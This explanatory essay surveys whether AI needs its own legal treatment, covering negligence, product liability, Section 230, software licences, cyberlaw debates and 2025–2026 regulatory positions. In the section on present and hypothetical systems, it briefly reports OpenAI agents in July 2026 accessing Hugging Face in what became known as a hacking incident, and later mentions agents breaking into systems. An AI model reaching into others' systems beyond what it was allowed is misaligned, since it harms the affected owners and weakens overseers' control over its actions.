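# Is AI a special case for the law? How both sides of the regulation debate argue from novelty and from ordinariness

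## What is being claimed when AI is called exceptional or ordinary?

AI exceptionalism is the view that artificial intelligence differs so much from earlier technologies that it needs its own legal treatment. Those who reject this view hold that AI is software, a product or a tool, and that courts and regulators can deal with it under existing law. Some exceptionalists ask governments to control AI closely, while others ask them to leave it alone for now. Those who consider AI ordinary are divided in the same way.

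### How a trained model differs from other software

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, points out that a spreadsheet formula gives the same output every time for the same input, and that a reader of the code can trace why. In machine learning, developers instead supply data and a training algorithm, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the data well. Nobody specifies line by line how the model should get from input to output. A model that forecasts reoffending, an example from the same paper, returns a probability that reflects patterns in past cases, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

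Lawyers care about this mainly because developers often cannot predict what a model will produce for a given input or explain the output afterwards. The difficulty of explanation is usually called opacity. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, a 2026 law review article, attributes both problems to developers letting the system find its own statistical method for reaching the answer, which is also how such systems come to outperform human experts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the strategies its models learn as "inscrutable to us" in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

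A model is still software in the sense that a computer executes it. *Wasted large language models* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of these systems, describes a model as a set of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds. The paper also uses computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's term "Software 2.0" to distinguish models from code that people write. A lawyer can accurately begin an argument by describing a model as software or by distinguishing it from human-written code.

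### The legal terms

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans, and the model misses a tumour. Under negligence law, the patient can recover damages from the hospital or the developer only by showing that it failed to take reasonable care. The Hand formula, from a 1947 American case, is one way to decide what care was reasonable. Under this formula, a defendant should have taken a precaution if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under strict liability, the patient need not prove that anyone was careless, only that the defendant's product or activity caused the injury.

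Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Some American courts consider a design defective if the product was less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect, and others do so if the maker failed to use a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

Liability applies after harm occurs, while advance regulation sets duties before then to test, report, or obtain approval or a licence. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to keep technical documentation and to design the systems so that people can oversee them.

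Federal law can displace US state law, which is called preemption. Several states have passed AI laws, and some in Congress have tried to preempt them, most visibly with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Such proposals tend to spare generally applicable laws, which govern conduct or harm whatever the technology, such as laws against fraud or discrimination. But a law written without AI in mind may still burden AI more than other technologies, and the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, expects courts to disagree about whether such a law is "generally applicable".

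### From a fact about AI to a rule about AI

The word "exceptionalism" covers a factual claim about AI and a legal one, and a person can accept the first but reject the second. The factual claim is that AI has properties that lawmakers did not foresee. People who make it usually add that existing law cannot handle those properties well, which requires a separate argument. The legal claim is that AI should have its own rules. These may be heavier than the ordinary ones, such as a testing requirement that applies to no other software, or lighter, such as a shield from lawsuits that makers of other products do not have.

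A complete argument for special treatment has three steps:

1. AI has property P.
2. Because of P, existing rule R works badly.
3. Lawmakers should therefore replace R with S.

The claim that AI is new supplies only step 1. For example, many scholars argue that negligence fails for AI because it covers only foreseeable harm and developers cannot foresee what a model will do. They often go on to propose strict liability. Herbosch accepts that AI is unpredictable but denies that negligence therefore fails, because a defendant generally needs to have foreseen only the category of harm, not the precise harm. The developer of the scan reader knows that it will miss some tumours, even without knowing which ones.

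Opacity is a bigger problem for the existing rule. An injured patient has to prove fault and show that it caused the injury. Since even a carefully built model makes errors, the patient must separate the errors caused by carelessness from those that would have happened anyway, and the developer may not have kept the records that would help. Herbosch considers this a real weakness in current liability law, but the model's opacity does not settle which remedy S should be. Some scholars want strict liability. The European Commission proposed in 2022 that courts should presume the causal link in some cases, but the EU later abandoned the proposal. Herbosch prefers to supplement existing law with narrow duties to document and to assign responsibility. These remedies differ greatly in cost.

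In the essay *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas tests the argument from novelty one property at a time. He lists the features people usually cite, which are the scope of AI's capabilities, its ability to learn, its reliance on historical data, and its rate of progress. He replies that blockchain also had novel and wide uses, but a group of friends using it to track borrowed books gives no one a reason to regulate it. The internet also grew very quickly in the 1990s, under deliberately light rules. Reliance on historical data raises questions about bias, but it also allows closer scrutiny than human decisions do. He concludes that even if AI is unique, heavier regulation "simply does not follow". This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether a particular rule fails for a particular kind of system, which can only be determined by examining each rule.

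The same novelty can also support different policies at different times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company suspected in the early years of commercial AI that the technology would reshape policy as nuclear weapons had reshaped geopolitics. Yet in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic concluded that developers should only have to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and an early statute might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and a government power to block their release. The belief that AI was extraordinary had not changed, but the evidence about specific risks had, above all in cybersecurity.

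Arguments from ordinariness also have a gap. Showing that AI resembles earlier software establishes that existing law covers it, but not that the law ever dealt well with earlier software. Someone who thinks software companies have always escaped liability too easily will not be reassured by the resemblance.

### Four positions

Since each claim about AI can support either more legal constraint or less, four positions result.

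The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, publicly archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), argues for restraint because AI is both important and new. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether that bureaucracy is state or federal. This is a reason to wait only if early rules do more harm than an early lack of rules.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of premise. It outlines legislation for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The proposals include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a slower pace at the frontier, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Ordinary products can't improve themselves this way, and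 the laws that govern them don't address it.

On the other side, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that existing law already covers many of the harms people fear from AI. Its examples include a notice from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, which created no new duties for firms that use AI and referred them to existing rules. Courts have likewise punished lawyers, without an AI statute, for filing briefs that cite cases an AI system invented. Cato adds that some existing rules may be too strict for AI and suggests letting regulators suspend them for limited trials.

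Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, also treats AI systems as software products and wants them to face "standards, testing and liability", as products in other high-impact industries do. Nuclear rules would apply to AI tools in the nuclear industry, and pharmaceutical rules to AI for drug discovery. Barrington, who researches deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, regards the claim that AI is "unprecedented" as a myth that technology companies cultivate to avoid accountability.

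| | Less legal constraint | More legal constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is new** | Hold off: the White House plan in AGORA warns against bureaucracy "at this early stage" | Add special rules: Amodei proposes testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits for frontier models |
| **AI is ordinary** | Add nothing: the Cato Institute relies on generally applicable law | Enforce existing law fully: Barrington wants product liability and safety frameworks to apply |

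The two positions in the bottom row can use the same slogan. Cato quotes Rohit Chopra, who as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2023 that "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Coming from a regulator, the sentence is a warning to firms, but Cato uses it to reassure legislators. The two positions disagree about how well existing law works. Cato thinks it already answers many of the high-risk concerns, while Barrington thinks large companies evade product liability by pleading that their technology is too complex and too broad.

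Individual people also combine claims of novelty with claims of ordinariness. Barrington grants that the scale and speed of the harms are new. Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and it proposes a fairly familiar kind of regulator for a very unusual technology, based on the Federal Aviation Administration.

### Present systems and hypothetical ones

Herbosch also criticizes other legal scholars who treat AI as exceptional for sometimes crediting present systems with the properties of hypothetical future ones. This criticism relies on the distinction between "weak" AI, which works within a limited domain, and "strong" AI or artificial general intelligence, which would act autonomously in any domain as a human can. A weak AI's specific output may be unpredictable, but the range of its possible outputs is predictable. The scan reader, for example, may misjudge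 a scan, but it will not withdraw money from a bank account. Herbosch cites an article in which Yavar Bathaee argues that AI undermines causation in tort law, and replies that the argument assumes a degree of unforeseeability that only strong AI would have.

Most of Herbosch's own examples are systems with one job, such as autonomous vehicles, medical decision support and software that ranks résumés. The reply still works for these. But Herbosch also places today's general-purpose and frontier models in the "weak" category because they fall short of general intelligence, and that classification no longer fits the abilities of 2026 systems. Models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, and Amodei reports similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance, law and translation. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could threaten the security of banks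 and critical infrastructure. A model with such varied abilities has no defined domain from which anyone could infer the range of its outputs.

AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and act on other systems with little supervision, widen the range again. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents went onto the internet in July 2026 to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This became known as a hacking incident.

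Herbosch's point about negligence holds up better against this than the claim about weak AI does. A court needs only a foreseeable category of harm, and intrusion into someone else's computers is a familiar category. Once a developer knows that its models are good at breaking into systems, it will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. So a gain in ability can make the resulting harm easier to foresee, legally, even if it makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. Herbosch accepts that harm from future systems may not be foreseeable. This is most likely with a kind of harm that no one has yet thought to test for.

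### What the word "AI" does to the argument

Luccioni and LaCroix, writing in November 2026, trace the problem to the term "AI" itself. It can refer to a computational method, a single model, an application, a research programme or a system that does not exist. In law, South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human cognition, while the EU and the United States emphasise autonomy. Because one word covers all of this, people come to speak of AI as a single entity, which seems unprecedented and independent of its makers. A company can then present its own failure as the entity's behaviour, and Luccioni and LaCroix call this kind of exceptionalism a "shield". In the Hugging Face case, they argue, talk of "rogue" agents recast OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks, even though familiar doctrines of corporate responsibility, cybersecurity and product safety were available.

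A vague word lets a speaker take a property of one kind of system and use it to argue against a rule that governs another kind. Herbosch finds this mistake in legal scholarship, and a company's lawyers could just as easily make it.

Whether vagueness protects anyone in court is less certain. The Hugging Face example concerns how people described an incident, and judges are not bound by public descriptions. Vagueness has not prevented a growing number of wrongful death and negligence suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT, which Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report. The plaintiffs in those suits rely on principles that apply to any commercial product.

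Luccioni and LaCroix go too far in their larger conclusion that policy intended to govern "AI" must fail if the word names no unified class of technologies. Legislatures often regulate mixed categories. "Consumer product" covers both ladders and toasters, and product safety law works well enough without a theory of what the two have in common. Their argument is stronger when they point to narrower laws, such as British legislation on models that generate child sexual abuse material and a Colorado act on discrimination by automated hiring systems. A legislature can write laws like these without first deciding what AI in general is.

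## What did earlier disputes over internet and software law show?

Lawyers argued for two decades over whether the internet was exceptional before they asked the same question about AI, and most of today's positions appeared in that earlier debate. Meanwhile, courts and Congress adopted lenient rules for websites and software. People now cite those rules either as a model for AI or as a mistake to avoid.

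### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace that no such subject existed. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) compared cyberspace law to a law of the horse. Courts hear many cases about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses, but a course that collected these cases would teach students little about contracts or torts. Even a future horse trader would do better to study the general rules. Easterbrook wanted lawyers to develop a sound law of intellectual property first and then apply it to computer networks.

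Easterbrook's main example was the photocopier. The machine was familiar and simple, yet nobody could say how many journal articles a researcher could lawfully copy. Appeals courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court had split four to four. Easterbrook thought lawyers who had not solved copying on paper were unlikely to design good rules for a network that was changing much faster. He expected his own knowledge of it to be out of date within five years. He advised lawmakers to "let people make their own arrangements" where nobody knows the best rule.

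Easterbrook still wanted some new law. People can't bargain over undefined rights, so he favoured clarifying copyright owners' control over electronic distribution and creating property rights in domain names. Both changes would apply a general principle to the internet. The approach works best where the people affected can bargain with each other, as an author and a reader can over the price of a copy. Someone defamed online by a stranger has no chance to bargain beforehand.

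Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied with two cases in which an old rule stops working although nobody has changed it. Laws against selling pornography to children work in shops because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but someone selling through a website in 1999 could not. Similarly, a shopper would notice a guard who wrote down her name and followed her around the store, and could leave, but an online seller could track her without her knowledge. In each case, the old protection had depended on a physical fact that no one had needed to write into law.

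Lessig listed four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. He rejected the view, common at the time, that the internet's nature put it beyond government control. He argued that it "has no nature", because people write the code and governments can make them rewrite it. Lawmakers can therefore require changes to the technology instead of adapting the law to it, as some later did with age checks. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a federal restriction on online indecency, partly because sites had no practical way to tell adults from children, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to verify visitors' ages.

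Lessig and Easterbrook disagreed less than the slogan suggests. Lessig accepted Easterbrook's standard that a specialised subject should illuminate the whole of law, and claimed that cyberspace met it. His argument also applies to AI, where a model's opacity may be hard to remove, but its developer chooses whether to keep logs and whether an agent needs approval before it acts.

### When does a technology count as exceptional?

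Neither of them offered a test for deciding which technologies deserve special treatment, but Calo (2015) proposed one in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. Under his test, a technology is exceptional when its arrival in everyday life requires "a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve or, if necessary, replace an existing balance of values. A few new statutes are not enough, since dozens of American states already had laws about drones or driverless cars. Nor does a technology have to escape existing government altogether, as some early internet theorists thought the internet would.

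Calo's examples include railways and radio. Negligence law existed before railways, but railway accidents arguably helped turn it into a general measure of liability. Radio led Congress to create a separate commission, the forerunner of the Federal Communications Commission.

Calo expected robots to qualify because of three properties:

- **Embodiment:** a robot's software can injure people and damage property.
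- **Emergence:** a robot can behave in useful ways that its makers did not specify and could not predict.
- **Social valence:** people respond to robots as if they were alive. One soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot.

He thought these properties might lead courts to rely less on foreseeability in tort cases and might justify a new regulatory agency.

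In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) denied that technologies have "essential qualities" from which lawyers can work. In 1991 an observer might have thought the internet was essentially anonymous and unaffected by national borders. By 1999 states could clearly control much of its traffic, and people were worried about surveillance. The qualities that seem essential depend on how people use a technology at the time.

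Balkin also argued that Calo's first property did not make robots exceptional, because machines have always been able to hurt people. Physical injury by robots looked like a special problem only in comparison with the lenient law for computers, under which judges had limited liability for financial losses from digital technology and Congress had given online services immunity.

Events since 2015 favour Balkin on this point, since many of the hardest recent disputes about AI concern chatbots and software agents, which have no bodies. Balkin declined to separate robots from other AI, and he listed defaming, defrauding, consoling and seducing people among the things algorithms could do. But Calo's other two properties fit chatbots well, because developers can't fully predict their output and some users treat them as companions. His list was a useful guess about where problems would arise, but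 a statute based on it might have covered delivery robots and missed ChatGPT.

In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017 draft, published 2018), Jones tested exceptionalism against history. If a technology's properties drove legal change, Jones reasoned, countries that adopted it should have changed their law in similar ways, but they often did not.

American lawyers commonly trace the right to privacy to the Kodak camera and an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis that warned about "instantaneous" photographs. But the Kodak of 1890 cost $25, and the one-dollar Brownie, which ordinary people could afford, did not arrive until 1900. In France, a court had already held in 1867 that the novelist Alexandre Dumas could withdraw his consent to the publication of photographs of himself with his mistress, even though he had sold the rights. Britain had the same cameras as America but relied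 on a duty of confidence between people who already had a relationship.

Governments split in a similar way over computers. The German state of Hesse passed a law on automated data processing at the start of the 1970s, and a 1973 Swedish law banned putting records into machine-readable form without official permission. American officials saw computers as a way to reduce error and waste in welfare programmes. Congress regulated federal agencies' records and credit reports but gave people no general rights over their data.

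Jones concludes that no technology has ever been exceptional. Her evidence refutes the idea that technology determines the content of the law, but it is weaker against Calo. His test is what a society must change to maintain its own balance of values, so countries with different values should be expected to make different changes. Computers did prompt legislation on both sides of the Atlantic within a decade, though each country responded in its own way.

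Jones also noticed that claims of novelty and ordinariness are useful in politics. At a Washington workshop on autonomous systems in January 2016, industry representatives pointed out that cars on sale already had cruise control and could park themselves, implying that driverless cars were not new and so needed no new rules. Other participants cited jobs, insurance and privacy as reasons to think the change was large.

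### How Section 230 turned novelty into immunity

In disputes over the internet, American companies gained more from the claim of novelty. In 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency restriction in the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 of the same act survived and became the best-known case of the law treating a new medium more lightly than an old one.

Under ordinary defamation law, a newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter can be liable for it as a publisher. A bookshop, as a distributor, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. Early online services fitted neither category well. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which had not reviewed the material in question, as a distributor. In 1995 a New York state court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. A service could therefore lower its legal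 risk by leaving everything up.

Congress wanted to reverse that incentive. One of the aims listed in the statute, available from GovInfo, is to remove disincentives to develop and use filtering tools. Its central clause bars treating an online service, or a user of one, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

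Section 230's wording left open whether a service could still be liable as a distributor once it knew about a libel. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it could not. An anonymous user had posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and had listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received a stream of abusive calls and complained to AOL, but further posts appeared. The court held that Section 230 barred his suit because it considered distributor liability a kind of publisher liability. It also feared that services facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts adopted this broad reading.

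A defendant who relies on the central clause must now satisfy three conditions:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the material.
3. Someone else provided that material.

The third condition has limited the defence. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that the defence did not cover Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, for its own questions about sex and family status, which it required users to answer. The statute also excludes federal criminal law and intellectual property claims from the defence.

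Jones quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who calls Section 230 a "flagship example" of internet exceptionalism, because the same words can create liability for a publisher in print but not online. The White House's argument for restraint on AI has the same structure.

Defenders of Section 230 mainly argue that it protects users' speech. *Section 230* (2023), a short brief from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), argues that people can publish and organise online without great resources only because Congress protected the services that carry their words, from email to Wikipedia. The person who made a statement remains responsible for it. Without this protection, a small site might remove lawful speech or close its forums, because it could not afford to check every post or defend a lawsuit for each one.

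Critics reply that people who write harmful posts are often anonymous or unable to pay, which leaves the victim with nobody to sue. They also object that a service can profit from material it is not liable for. A proposed rewrite from Senator Warner's office would remove protection where a service created or funded the speech, or accepted payment to make it available. It would also require the service to prove that it qualifies for the defence.

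As Jones notes, other countries make platforms liable once they know about unlawful content, and those countries have social media too, so the internet did not need immunity as broad as *Zeran*'s to function. But their experience does not show how much lawful speech platforms delete to avoid liability, which was the court's concern.

Section 230 fits generative AI poorly. It protects a service from liability for information that another person provided, but a chatbot generates its own sentences, even though it is responding to a user and was trained on other people's writing. A developer who wants equivalent protection would have a better chance of getting it from a new statute.

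### How ordinary software came to carry little liability

Software makers received no comparable statute. They reached a similar position largely through general contract and tort law.

Software sellers limited their liability mainly through the licence. American sales law implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but a seller can disclaim the promise and limit the buyer's remedy, often to a refund. In his 1996 talk, Easterbrook defended enforcing standard terms. He argued that buyers don't write the terms but don't design a computer's circuits either, and that better terms cost more, just as a bigger disk does. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), Washington State's supreme court enforced a limit on remedies against a construction company whose bidding software had made its bid about $1.95 million too low. The company could recover no more than the licence fee.

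A customer who loses in contract might sue in tort, but the economic loss rule usually bars tort claims for purely financial harm from a defective product. The customer must then rely on the contract, under which the maker owes almost nothing. Calo cites a 1994 decision in which an appeals court used the rule to reject a claim against IBM over lost data.

Whether code is a product is also in doubt. Courts developed strict product liability for tangible things and have generally refused to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court held that mushroom pickers who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia could not recover from its publisher, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court remarked in passing that software that fails to do its job might be different, so the decision settled little about software.

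Calo explains the leniency partly by how computers worked. They were general-purpose machines that ran programs from many sources and crashed often, so it was hard to assign blame among the hardware maker, the programmers and the user. Judges also wanted the industry to grow, and they could be lenient because the usual loss was a file or some working time. When faulty software physically injured someone, courts did allow tort suits to proceed.

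As this history shows, calling AI "ordinary" is ambiguous, because the law is more lenient towards ordinary software than towards ordinary products. If AI is treated like software, licences shift most losses to customers, and a victim may first have to establish that the code counts as a product. The manufacturer of an ordinary product, by contrast, is liable for injuries caused by defects, even to people who never bought anything from it, and generally cannot avoid that liability through contract terms.

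The choice of baseline matters more for some harms than for others. If an AI agent deletes a company's accounts, the customer may be no better off under the product baseline, because the economic loss rule applies to ordinary products too. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand, the worker has a familiar product claim, whatever software the robot runs. The choice matters most when AI injures someone through words, as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Under the software baseline, the developer can compare the answer to a passage in the mushroom encyclopedia, while under the product baseline, the court asks whether the design was defective. Courts have begun to rule on whether chatbots are products.

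General legal rules produced most of the law's leniency toward software, without any theory that software was special, because software failures mostly caused financial loss. The same rules could be much stricter for AI if its failures more often injure people.

### What the precedents can tell us about AI

Herbosch, who would repair gaps in existing law rather than replace it, concludes from this literature that technologies rarely disrupt law and that claims of disruption tend to ignore the compromises already built into existing rules. This is a reason to start with existing law, but not a reliable basis for estimating how likely AI is to fit it. Jones counts no exceptional technologies and Calo counts several, because they define "exceptional" differently. Calo's test is also easier to apply in hindsight, since nobody could have known from the first railway accidents how far negligence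 law would spread.

The earlier debate was a poor guide to the form AI law would take. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, recalls that scholars first asked what should happen when a machine replaces a human driver, doctor or judge. Regulators turned instead to risk regulation, which applies in advance and often requires companies to assess a system's likely effects. Kaminski argues that this can suit AI better than lawsuits do because the harms are often spread across many people, their causes are hard to trace, and some have not happened yet. Section 230 and the software cases concern who pays after a loss, so they provide little evidence about whether testing a model before release would work.

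The earlier disputes also can't show that lenient law caused the American internet industry's success. Its companies grew under broad immunity and weak software liability, but they also had a large home market and abundant venture capital. Anyone who cites Section 230 as proof that AI needs light rules has to separate the effects of these factors. Comparing the United States with Europe doesn't separate them, because Europe differed in all of them.

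Early choices about internet law can last for decades. Congress passed Section 230 for message boards and dial-up services, and thirty years later it still protects some of the largest companies in the world. This matters for proposals to hold off on AI rules, because a liability shield would itself be an AI-specific rule, adopted when Congress knows least about the technology. If Congress only waits, courts can keep applying general law to new cases and legislators can act when they know more.

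## If AI is ordinary technology, does existing law suffice?

Without an AI statute, courts decide AI cases under the general law of negligence, defamation, fraud and contract. People who consider AI an ordinary technology agree that this law applies. Some conclude that legislators should add nothing to it. Others want governments to enforce it much more strictly and add safety rules like those for aircraft or drugs.

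### General rules and slow courts

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues at length against adding new laws for AI. He contends that good legal rules depend on what people do to each other, not on the tools they use. Robbing someone with a 3D-printed gun, for example, is the same wrong as robbing them with a sword.

Defamation law can apply to a chatbot's statements, though the fit is less obvious because no person writes them. ChatGPT, for example, falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. The law requires that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, usually at least through carelessness, but not that a person wrote it. In 1983, an American court applied it to a telephone company that misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in its directory. Dickinson concludes that a developer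 is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the developer learned of it and kept publishing it.

A Georgia court decided such a case in 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated text for a journalist saying that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge applied ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the output and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The ruling supports Dickinson's claim that courts can decide these disputes without a new statute, but it doesn't show that the existing rule is good. Anyone who thinks Walters should have won will want a stricter rule.

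Dickinson concedes that opacity strains the law of negligence and defective design. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause may lie in the code, the training data or an interaction between several subsystems. He thinks courts could respond in several ways:

- **Change nothing.** Victims who can't prove fault recover nothing, and people insure themselves against such losses.
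- **Impose strict liability**, as courts already do for manufacturing defects.
- **Presume carelessness** when an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through carelessness. In 2013 a federal court let a suit over suddenly accelerating Toyotas proceed, although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software fault with certainty.
- **Compare safety records.** Under a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, an AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the average for all the people and machines doing the same task.

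General law is flexible, but these options differ as much as rival statutes would. The victim bears the whole loss if courts change nothing, and the developer bears it under strict liability. Presuming carelessness fits trained models poorly, since even a carefully built model makes errors. Dickinson deliberately leaves the choice open. A judge who imposed strict liability on AI systems because of their opacity would be making an AI-specific rule, just as a legislature would.

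Courts make law only in cases that reach a judgment, which can take years. Dickinson cites a suit over a driver who died when his Tesla steered into a highway barrier on Autopilot, and another over a motorcyclist struck by a General Motors test vehicle. Both cases settled, so neither produced a ruling on who is responsible for an opaque system. The Tesla settlement came six years after the crash. Some cases do reach a verdict, and in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for another death involving Autopilot.

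### The cost of early statutes

Dickinson relies as much on the weaknesses of legislatures as on the strengths of courts. He starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". A good statute on self-driving cars would have to reflect the state of sensor technology, local roads and weather, and how much risk different people will accept for convenience. No central body can collect all of this, and people often don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. Researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after at least a century of interest in the question, and Dickinson sees little hope of doing better with generative AI.

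Legislators who lack knowledge turn to the companies that have it, and those companies can shape the rules to suit themselves. Compliance costs can also favour large firms, even those that did not help draft the rules. Dickinson points to Bluesky, a small social network that stopped operating in Mississippi after the state passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages.

Statutes can also outlast the problem that prompted them. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers. Prosecutors later used it against a police officer who had used his work access to a licence-plate database to run a search for private reasons. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected their reading 6–3, partly because it would have made it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook against the site's terms.

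These examples show how technology statutes go wrong, but they don't show that courts do better. Judicial decisions can be just as hard to undo. The broad immunity in *Zeran* was a court's reading of Section 230, and it has lasted almost thirty years. The knowledge problem is also much more serious for some statutes than others. Legislators need to know a great deal to prescribe how a model should work, but very little to require developers to keep logs and report accidents. The reports would give courts and legislators some of the knowledge they lack.

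Dickinson accepts that new technology sometimes requires legal change, as long as the change is rare, modest and general. He prefers broad standards such as "reasonable care" to exact rules, because courts can apply a standard to facts nobody foresaw. The drawback is uncertainty, and he notes that most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on driving unreasonably fast. Montana tried such a ban from 1995 until 1998, when its supreme court found it too vague. A small AI company has a similar problem if it can't tell how much testing a jury will consider reasonable.

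The Cato Institute leaves more room for legislation. The proposals it discusses for a federal moratorium on state AI rules would block only laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI, and Cato suggests clarifying that states may still update general laws to cover violations committed with AI. States would still have little power to regulate the models themselves. This works well for harms that occur when someone uses a model, such as a fraudulent advertisement, but less well for harms that arise earlier, such as a break-in by agents that a developer is still testing. A state could punish the break-in but could not require precautions against it.

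### Liability in place of regulation

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for leading companies to slow development of their most advanced models. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI czar until March, replied that they were free to do so. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his argument that product liability and market pressure already discipline these companies. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him telling them to stop pretending they need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability".

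A few days later Sacks circulated an interview in which Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir and a small investor in Anthropic, also called for liability and attacked regulation. Lonsdale fears that a few leading companies will write the rules and become "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*).

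Sacks's worry that approval might replace liability has some basis. Once the Food and Drug Administration has approved a high-risk medical device, patients generally cannot sue the maker under state law for a dangerous design, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval preempts such claims. But a year later the court let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that the same agency had approved. The rulings differed mainly because Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for prescription drugs, so whether approval displaces liability depends on how Congress drafts the statute.

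Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, rejects the choice between liability and regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees with Lonsdale that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but doesn't see this as a reason to oppose regulation. Aviation, for example, has both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, added the examples of cars, drugs and financial services. In these industries, the government sets standards, verifies compliance and investigates incidents, and companies are also liable for harm. Marcus also quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who pointed out that relying on liability still means passing new laws or working out how current ones apply to AI.

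The examples show that liability does not generally make regulation unnecessary. Whether AI needs both depends on what each does better. In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell identified four relevant conditions. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator could, and it saves administrative costs because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

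Frontier AI companies know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability over regulation. But opacity makes fault hard to prove, and the worst harms the companies themselves describe could cost more than their assets are worth. Shavell thought a combination of liability and regulation was often best when some conditions favour one and some favour the other.

### Stronger enforcement of ordinary law

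Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, also wants ordinary law to govern AI, but she considers companies' claims of novelty an attempt to escape it. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that companies are using predictions of catastrophe to seek preemption of state laws, their own regulator and an antitrust waiver. She traces this habit of trying to escape the law to the thirty years in which Section 230 protected internet companies, many of whose investors and staff moved into AI.

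Teachout wants stronger rights for private people to sue, better whistleblower laws and enforcement by state attorneys general. A company that captures a federal agency would then still face other enforcers. She also wants new safety statutes, which she thinks don't conflict with existing law. She argues that lawsuits over dangerous cars and drugs led companies to disclose risks, and that those disclosures led to rules on seat belts and labelling.

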